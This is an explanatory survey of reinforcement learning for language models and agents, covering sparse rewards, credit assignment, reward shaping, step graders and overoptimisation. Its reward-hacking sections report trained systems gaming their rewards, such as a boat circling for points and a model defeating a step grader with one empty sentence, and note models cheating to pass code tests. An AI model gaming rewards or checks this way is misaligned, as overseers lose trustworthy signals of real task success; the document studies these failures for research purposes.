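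Evidence from inside the models doesn't settle the matter either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a model with 1 billion parameters through training and found no change in how its internal activity represented arithmetic mistakes. The model's pass@256 still rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, although that is a difference of only three problems out of 128. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that appeared only after training. At least one of them responds to the standard phrase that introduces a final answer, so it seems to reflect how the model presents answers more than a new way of reasoning.

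The case that training adds new abilities is stronger for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. After training in the search environment, Zhai and colleagues' agent solved five two-step questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and could no longer solve one that the base model could. A model given supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions gained three and lost seven. Some of these gains and losses are probably chance. The numbers are small, and a model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail 64 times in a row more often than not. On maths problems, which the agents had not trained on, three were gained and three lost.

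*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained agents beat their base models at every number of attempts tested, provided the agents had enough turns. Much of the improvement was in recovering from errors, not in choosing better individual actions generally. When both models faced the same situation in a coding task, the trained model made the better choice only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand.

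Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model was fairly likely to choose the trained agents' individual actions, but much less likely to produce the complete sequences. Suppose a task takes 20 specific actions, and the base model chooses each with probability 0.5. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model will succeed in about 12% of attempts.

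Whether training has given a model a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts it could in principle solve anything. For someone who runs an agent once, a rise in the success rate from one in a million to 12% is in practice a new ability. On short, familiar maths problems, most of the evidence suggests that training makes models more reliable rather than giving them new abilities. Nearly all of that evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the finding may not hold for leading companies' much larger models.

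### What a passed check proves

A passed check proves only that the result met the condition the program tested. For a formal proof, the program checks every step, so a pass means the proof is valid, although the theorem may still be a poor translation of what the mathematician meant. For an ordinary maths problem, the program usually checks only the final answer, so a sound derivation and a guess with an invented justification can earn the same reward, as Wang and colleagues point out.

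Wen and colleagues show why training can improve reasoning even when the reward checks only the final answer. Suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. In a large group of attempts, sound ones get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning overall. But every right answer gets +1.69, including the 31% that come from unsound attempts. When Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. A rise in accuracy also doesn't prove that the model learned from correct answers, since some models improve when the reward has nothing to do with correctness (discussed in a later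 section).

A failed check can also be misleading. In Zhai and colleagues' environment, an agent that answers "American" scores 0 if the recorded answer is "United States". Code that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs, and the model may have cheated to pass, which a later section examines.

A check at the end of a long task also doesn't show what the agent did along the way. In one of Zhu and colleagues' coding runs, the reward for finished tasks rose by 0.33 during training while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.10. An agent that deletes a file and then restores it can score the same as one that never touched it. The deletion does no harm in a container that resets after every attempt, but the same habit could do damage with a bank transfer or a customer database, where the agent may not be able to undo its mistake.

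## What happens when feedback is rare or late?

Suppose an agent fixes a certain kind of software fault once in every thousand attempts. Training it on that fault involves two separate problems. The first is exploration, which means producing any success at all. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which of the agent's many actions caused the success.

A task can make success hard to find without making it hard to tell which actions led to it, and vice versa. A suitcase lock with a three-digit code takes a lot of exploration, but once it opens, it's clear which code worked. An agent that completes half of its jobs, each requiring sixty calls, has plenty of successes, but a single score for each job doesn't show which calls helped.

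### Waiting for a success

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, all eight attempts in a group will fail with probability 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from the reward in those groups, because every score equals the group's average. The developer needs about 1,000 attempts per success, regardless of group size.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each of N attempts succeeds with probability p, they all get the same score with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For groups of eight, that is 43% when p is 0.1, 0.8% when p is 0.5, and 99.2% when p is 0.999, so tasks that are far too easy waste as much computing as tasks that are far too hard.

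A single success is also weak evidence. In a simplified setting, Song and colleagues prove that reliably estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/p attempts, or about a thousand here.

### What the policy learns in the meantime

When successes are scarce, training can reinforce habits that happened to come before them but didn't cause them. Suppose an agent reinstalls a library in half of its attempts, which makes no difference to the result. If two attempts in a group of eight succeed, there is a 25% chance that both included the reinstallation. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If three of the six failures also included the reinstallation, the advantages of the attempts that included it add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.7, and the update makes reinstalling more likely. If the agent has twenty such habits, on average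 five of them will appear in both successes. These errors cancel out over many groups, but an agent that rarely succeeds has few groups to learn from.

A policy can also settle early on a mediocre strategy. Imagine a set of puzzles in which 30% have no solution, and the right answer to those is "infeasible". A model that always gives this answer scores 30%. If a model's attempts to solve a puzzle succeed only once in a thousand tries, training will favour answering "infeasible" until the model rarely attempts a solution, which makes successes even rarer. Song and colleagues saw ordinary reinforcement learning get stuck in much this way, with a model answering that every problem was infeasible.

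Delay makes it hard to credit the right actions, even when successes are common. If the only reward comes after sixty calls and the discount rate γ is 0.9, the last call has a return of 1 and the first has a return of 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002. If the first call found the bug, it gets almost no credit. Setting γ to 1 fixes this, but then every call has the same return, whether or not it helped.

### Rewarding progress along the way

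Developers can add small rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping, but a program may learn to collect them without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles near the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

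The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with numbers. Every move loses 1 point, arriving earns 100, and a move in the right direction earns an extra 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back gains 1 point each time, so if the ride has no length limit, the bicycle earns more by repeating this forever than by arriving.

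Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which would normally be higher closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position. Moving back now reduces the reward by an extra 3, so a trip forward and back still loses 2, as it did under the original reward.

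The added terms cancel along any path. For three moves, from s₀ to s₃, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

If every episode ends in a situation with potential zero, the added rewards contribute only −Φ(s₀) to the return, and no action can change that amount. Every policy's return from s₀ shifts equally, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy come out best.

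The condition about the ending is easy to break. If training cuts off an attempt after fifty turns while the potential is still high, the agent keeps the reward it got for getting close. It may then get more reward by staying near the goal than by taking a risk to reach it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, the added rewards have the same effect as different starting estimates of how good each action is, so they can speed up learning or slow it down depending on the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit depends on the learner's initial estimates and the task's original rewards. The ideal potential would be the return that the best policy can earn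 from each situation, but a designer who already knew those returns would have little need to train the system.

The cancellation is a particular problem for language models trained with GRPO, which usually compares the total rewards of whole attempts. If eight failed attempts start from the same prompt and end at potential zero, shaping adds the same amount to each total, so their scores are still equal. The developer can break the tie by giving lasting credit for partial progress, but then the theorem no longer applies.

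### Grading each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model learns only from whether final answers were right. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step seven, a good process reward model can mark the first six steps as correct and the seventh as the mistake.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths. One model learned by reinforcement learning from final answers alone, and another learned to copy people's worked solutions. They gave wrong final answers about equally often, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

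The researchers then had people mark the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions, and trained a step grader on these labels. They trained the copying model further against this grader and also used the grader to choose among the model's final attempts, which brought faulty reasoning down to 3.8%. An outcome grader, trained only on final answers, did just as well, at 3.4%. Its scores matched people's judgements of the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

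Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for grading steps, using harder problems and far more data. They collected 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions. Their step grader chose among many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, and chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent maths and science exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

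However, Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't use its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a model learns to get high scores from the grader.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran that test on two publicly available step graders, Skywork and Qwen. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, with a grader's score as the only reward. With Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's grader checks for the first wrong step, and a solution that makes no mathematical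 claims has none.

To find out what Skywork's grader was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. The rest didn't come from correct mathematics either, given how few problems the model solved.

A grader's robustness in one test also did not reliably predict its robustness in another. The researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. These strings raised the score given by a small version of Skywork's grader from 0.24 to 0.95, but lowered the score given by Qwen's. Yet Qwen's grader was the one that a single empty sentence defeated in training.

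This was a harsh test, because such a small model can solve very few AIME problems, and getting high scores from the grader was much easier. A stronger model that also had its final answers checked might do better, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of reward. *VeriGate* (2026) also advises against using step graders as the main reward, though it accepts that they improve credit assignment.

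*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests replacing the learned step grader with a program that checks whether each step produces the right kind of result. For instance, a step that looks up a delivery date would have to return a date. The program is harder to exploit than a learned grader, but it would still accept a wrong date.

### Making success less rare

Hindsight relabelling lets a system learn from failed attempts. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal changed to whatever the attempt achieved. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, it can learn from the relabelled attempts how to reach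 many different goals, including the original one.

One test of relabelling used a row of zeros and ones that the policy had to turn into a target row by flipping one digit at a time. The policy got a reward of −1 for every step until it matched the target. The algorithm could handle rows of up to 13 digits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. With relabelling, a simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects, and it learned better from simple success-or-failure rewards than from shaped ones.

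Relabelling needs a goal that the outcome would satisfy. This is easy to find for a puck, because the goal is a position. It is harder for a maths problem. If a model answers 41 when the correct answer is 42, 41 is the right answer to some other problem, but nobody knows which one. Luck causes a different error. If a puck reaches its final position by bouncing off a stray glove, the shot is still relabelled as a good way of getting there. *ARCHER* (2018) compares the resulting bias to hindsight bias in people, who overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened.

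A curriculum starts with easier versions of a task. In the earlier example of a 20-action task, the untrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts. If each attempt starts with the first 15 actions already done, the same model succeeds once in 32 attempts, and 22% of groups of eight contain a success. The starting point can then move back a little at a time. When Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't get the robot arm to pick up a box, they similarly began half the episodes with the box already in its grip. They later found that putting the target on the table some of the time, instead of always in the air, was enough.

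Someone has to supply the easier versions, though, and those versions have to cover the skills the full task requires. An agent that always starts after the bug has been found, for example, gets no practice at finding bugs.

Exploration bonuses reward the policy for reaching situations it has seldom seen. A common form is a bonus that shrinks with the number of previous visits, such as 1/√n for the nth visit. This helps when a policy keeps repeating itself, but not when there are too many possibilities to explore. A row of 40 binary digits has about a trillion arrangements, and Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that visiting a wider variety of them would hardly help. A bonus can also become the policy's main source of reward. For example, an agent rewarded for unfamiliar text could keep collecting the bonus by printing random numbers. Since such a bonus isn't a difference in potential,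 the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Tracing credit through long agent tasks

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a weakness in GRPO's baseline, which is the average reward from the start of the task. Suppose an agent normally succeeds 10% of the time, but in one attempt it has found the bug and now has an 80% chance. A careless edit then lowers the chance to 50%. The average reward after that edit is 0.5, well above the baseline of 0.1, so on average GRPO reinforces the careless edit. With enough attempts from exactly that point, better edits would be reinforced more strongly and the agent would learn to prefer them. But in a long task, the agent may never be in exactly that situation again.

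The same paper's method, HCAPO, looks back from the end of an episode. It compares how likely an action was at the time with how likely it appears given that the episode succeeded. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to simplify this comparison:

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The right-hand side is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. If finding the bug raises the chance from 10% to 40%, the ratio is 4. Needlessly reinstalling a library leaves the chance at 10%, so the ratio is 1. Deleting a file needed for the repair might lower the chance to 2%, for a ratio of 0.2.

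*GraphHCA* saves a good deal of computing because it estimates only one number per situation, the chance of success, and avoids the extra run of the language model that HCAPO needs over finished episodes. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, that run brought HCAPO's time for credit assignment to about 10 seconds, the longest of all the methods compared. If no attempt has succeeded, though, every GraphHCA estimate is zero and the ratio is undefined, so even perfect credit assignment can't replace exploration.

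*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for single steps. It weights the two by how improbable the model's output was at each step, which the training program has already calculated. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the method had the highest average success rate among those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. But an improbable output isn't always an important decision. For example, the wording of a search may be improbable only because the model had several wordings to choose from, all of which would have worked.

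Most such methods are for tasks like the one in *Self-Credit* (2026), where an agent takes a series of actions and gets a single score of 0 or 1 for its final answer. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers have tested them on episodes of only 5 to 30 turns. In much longer tasks, estimating the credit for every turn takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable. Most of the methods also assume that the final score is correct. If the score comes from an uncertain reward model, they can assign precise credit to individual turns even when the agent failed the task.

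### Written feedback in place of a number

A score of 0 shows only that an attempt failed. A written comment can also give the reason, for example that the model misread the third clue. This helps with both problems because it identifies the faulty step and may lead to a success that would otherwise have taken the model a thousand attempts.

Song and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters attempt a problem, gave it a critique written by a model with 235 billion, and let it try again. A model that improves only after a critique is little use to someone who wants a good first answer, so the researchers tried two ways to carry the improvement over to the first attempt. In self-distillation, the model learns to produce its second attempt from the original problem alone. In feedback modelling, it learns to predict what the critique will say. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt.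 "GRPO with critiques" just rewards both attempts.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (grids) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (school competitions) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
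| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

On Binary Matrix, the model started with a success rate of 1 in 1,000. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 12.5%, so the model could still learn when success was rare. Three methods that used critiques each reached at least 95%. Feedback Descent, which uses written feedback without changing the model's weights, reached only 0.5%. On the other two puzzles, critiques made little difference unless the model had to learn from them directly. The gains in maths were much smaller.

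The critic was about thirty times larger than the model being trained, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge passing to the smaller one. But the content of the critiques also mattered, because self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced them with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

Self-distillation also needed a different baseline. When critiques help nearly all second attempts succeed, comparing those attempts with each other gives the successful ones advantages near zero, so the model learns almost nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead compared each second attempt's reward with the average reward of the first attempts. If that average is 0.1, a correct second attempt has an advantage of 0.9.

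Some written feedback is less informative than a critique. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a raw failure message often shows that something went wrong but not which decision caused it. An error at call sixty may result from a bad choice at call four, so the model has to solve the credit-assignment problem itself before it can use the message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models on feedback such as error messages, found larger gains for larger models, while weaker models sometimes did worse than with GRPO.

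Too much information can also be harmful. In these methods, the teacher is often the same model with extra material in its prompt. If that material includes the answer, the teacher may write as though it already knew the answer, and the student copies that confidence without having the material to justify it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that full worked solutions harmed models that reason at length. Critiques that kept the correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones helped, as did the results of running the model's code.

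*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes how the damage can build up. The teacher and student share weights, so each update that trains the student to imitate traces of the hidden answer also makes the teacher rely on that answer more. The next update then contains more of these traces. Eventually they determine almost the whole update, and training collapses.

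## Why can a higher score mean a worse result?

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. They earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress itself. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that researchers trained on this score, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets over and over, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

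The boat's reward for progress had a flaw, as did the reward for the bicycle that rode in circles. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Suppose the course has 40 targets, each worth a point. Among boats that are still learning to steer, one with 20 points has usually got further than one with 10, so the score is a good guide to progress. But a boat that races the course can't score more than 40, while one that circles the lagoon 14 times scores 42. Training that keeps raising the score will eventually favour circling over racing.

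This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The law is only a saying and doesn't specify which measures fail or how soon.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, which measures the intended objective, and let J′(π) be its average return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

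J′(π′) > J′(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it is not hackable. A higher score then means that the robot cleaned more of the counted rooms, which gains the owner at least 1 point, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1.

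However, this proxy is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random, and starts by cleaning each room half the time. The proxy return is 1.0 and the true return is 1.5. If the robot changes to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30%, the proxy return rises to 1.1 and the true return falls to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

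The proof depends on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. For each situation and action, multiply the reward by the (discounted) number of times the policy is expected to take that action there, then add up the results. When policies can act at random, the possible visit counts fill a solid region, so from any point inside it, a small step in any direction leads to another possible policy. Each reward rises fastest in one direction. Let u be that direction for the true reward and v for the proxy, both with length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction v − u changes the two returns in proportion to

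proxy: v · (v − u) = 1 − cos θ
true reward: u · (v − u) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, the proxy rises and the true reward falls. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

With a finite list of policies, small steps between policies may not be possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that, unless all the policies on such a list have the same visit counts, some safe proxy isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness, doesn't help because both sets still allow small steps. Language models generate tokens by random sampling, so the result for finite lists gives their developers little reassurance.

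The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that it will do much harm. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable even if the only harmful change lowers the true reward by a millionth of a point. The definition also covers policies that score badly on the proxy but happen to earn a high true reward, and they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

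### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage optimisation does. Getting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices to serve as proxies. They optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's responses were really improving.

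They optimised with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, where they sampled n responses from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights, but it makes high-scoring responses more common. This moves the output away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

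Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward followed the curve

gain = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Beyond that, the output is worse than if nobody had optimised anything. Reaching d = 5 would take the best of about 200 billion responses, so best-of-n could never overshoot with such a good proxy. If b is 0.4, the gain peaks at 0.63 with the best of about 12 responses, and disappears with the best of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

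For PPO, with different values of a and b, the curve was

gain = d(a − b ln d)

For PPO, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). The peak is therefore 37% of the way to the zero point, compared with 50% for best-of-n. PPO also moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

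The true reward fell more slowly when the proxy reward models were larger. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. Each policy's true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

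Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves of equal width. Responses that score 2 points above the mean then have a true reward 1 point above the mean, on average. The highest-scoring response will usually be worse than its score implies, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues think the true reward fell mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

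### What later work found about the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature these methods exploit.

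In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, as n grows in best-of-n and related methods, the true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement, steady decline, or a fall followed by a rise. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of responses can find the best n without worrying about a second peak.

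Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting policy raises this limit only until K reaches the logarithm on the right. If σ and p are both 1, K reaches it at about 7 for 600 comparisons and 13 for 300,000. The limit on the gain rises from 3.8 to 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues also proved that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can get to within a factor of about 1.4 of this limit when K and M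 are large.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gain for each amount of data grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula, the square root of a logarithm, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while growth with the square root of M explained only 80.3%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so this test doesn't really distinguish it from the predicted formula. The theory also doesn't predict how fast the true reward falls if the policy moves too far.

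Another option is to pause training occasionally, collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a PPO run into k such rounds adds bd ln k to the final gain, assuming that a and b stay the same. Each doubling of k therefore adds the same amount. Wang and colleagues cite later experiments in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains in each new round.

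### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model can judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did no more than stopping training early would have done. At any distance from the starting policy, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, suppose the starting policy's responses have errors above t with probability 1/t³. Now change the policy so that such errors occur with probability 10/t instead:

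| Size of error, t | Probability at the start | Probability after the change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

In both cases the average reward rises by at least 10, because an error of at least t occurs 10/t of the time. But the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the penalty barely discourages the change. Nearly all the responses are the same as before, and the user gets no benefit from the higher reward. If the starting probability were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would stay at about 10 however large t became, and the penalty would still have an effect.

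Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They tested two publicly available reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

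This seems to conflict with the curves, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't make the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the response. In their example, the true reward follows a bell curve around 0, and the reward model scores every response correctly except those between −1 and 1, where it makes large random errors. The highest scores go almost entirely to these middling responses, so selecting for a very high score almost always yields a response with a true reward of at most 1, although much better ones exist. Because the errors are light-tailed and average zero, a developer could easily mistake this reward model for a safe one.

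### Comparing with a starting policy

If nearly every proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, the definition can't help a developer choose between proxies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call it too restrictive and suggest comparing the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or a model after supervised fine-tuning. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

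One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward depends on everyone's total travel time, but the cars are trained on a proxy, average speed, which is closely related to travel time when people drive normally. The cars learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic already on the motorway could move fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. People almost never do this, so the relationship between speed and travel time in normal driving didn't hold when the cars did it.

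The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation and g the proxy gain over the base policy, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [g − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far a policy has moved. If ρ is 0.8, the proxy gain g is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the policy moves further for the same proxy gain and χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may fall.

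Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty because it grows much faster than a KL penalty when a policy does something the base policy rarely does. Suppose the base policy does something once in 100,000 attempts and the trained policy does it once in 100. The KL divergence is only 0.06, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10. They apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time takes nearly normal actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

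They tested the idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and on a chatbot. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
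| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

For a chatbot that writes one response, penalising situations and penalising actions are equivalent, which may be why the KL penalty did nearly as well there. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools over many turns. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer normally can't see.

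A developer can't observe ρ directly either. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, add that the guarantee is weaker than it needs to be. They worked out the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation and trained policies to do well even in that case. In the example, their formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8 when χ² is 1, but makes almost no difference when χ² is 4. Both guarantees cover only policies limited to actions the base policy sometimes takes. If the base policy never blocks a slip road, the correlation gives no information about the result of blocking one.

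### Is reward hacking a problem of compression?

Wang and colleagues try to unify these findings with the proxy compression hypothesis. People want many things from a model, such as truth, safety and a suitable tone, and a reward compresses them into one number. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can then get the same score. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever of these responses is easiest to produce. When developers update the policy and the grader together, the two may develop the same blind spots.

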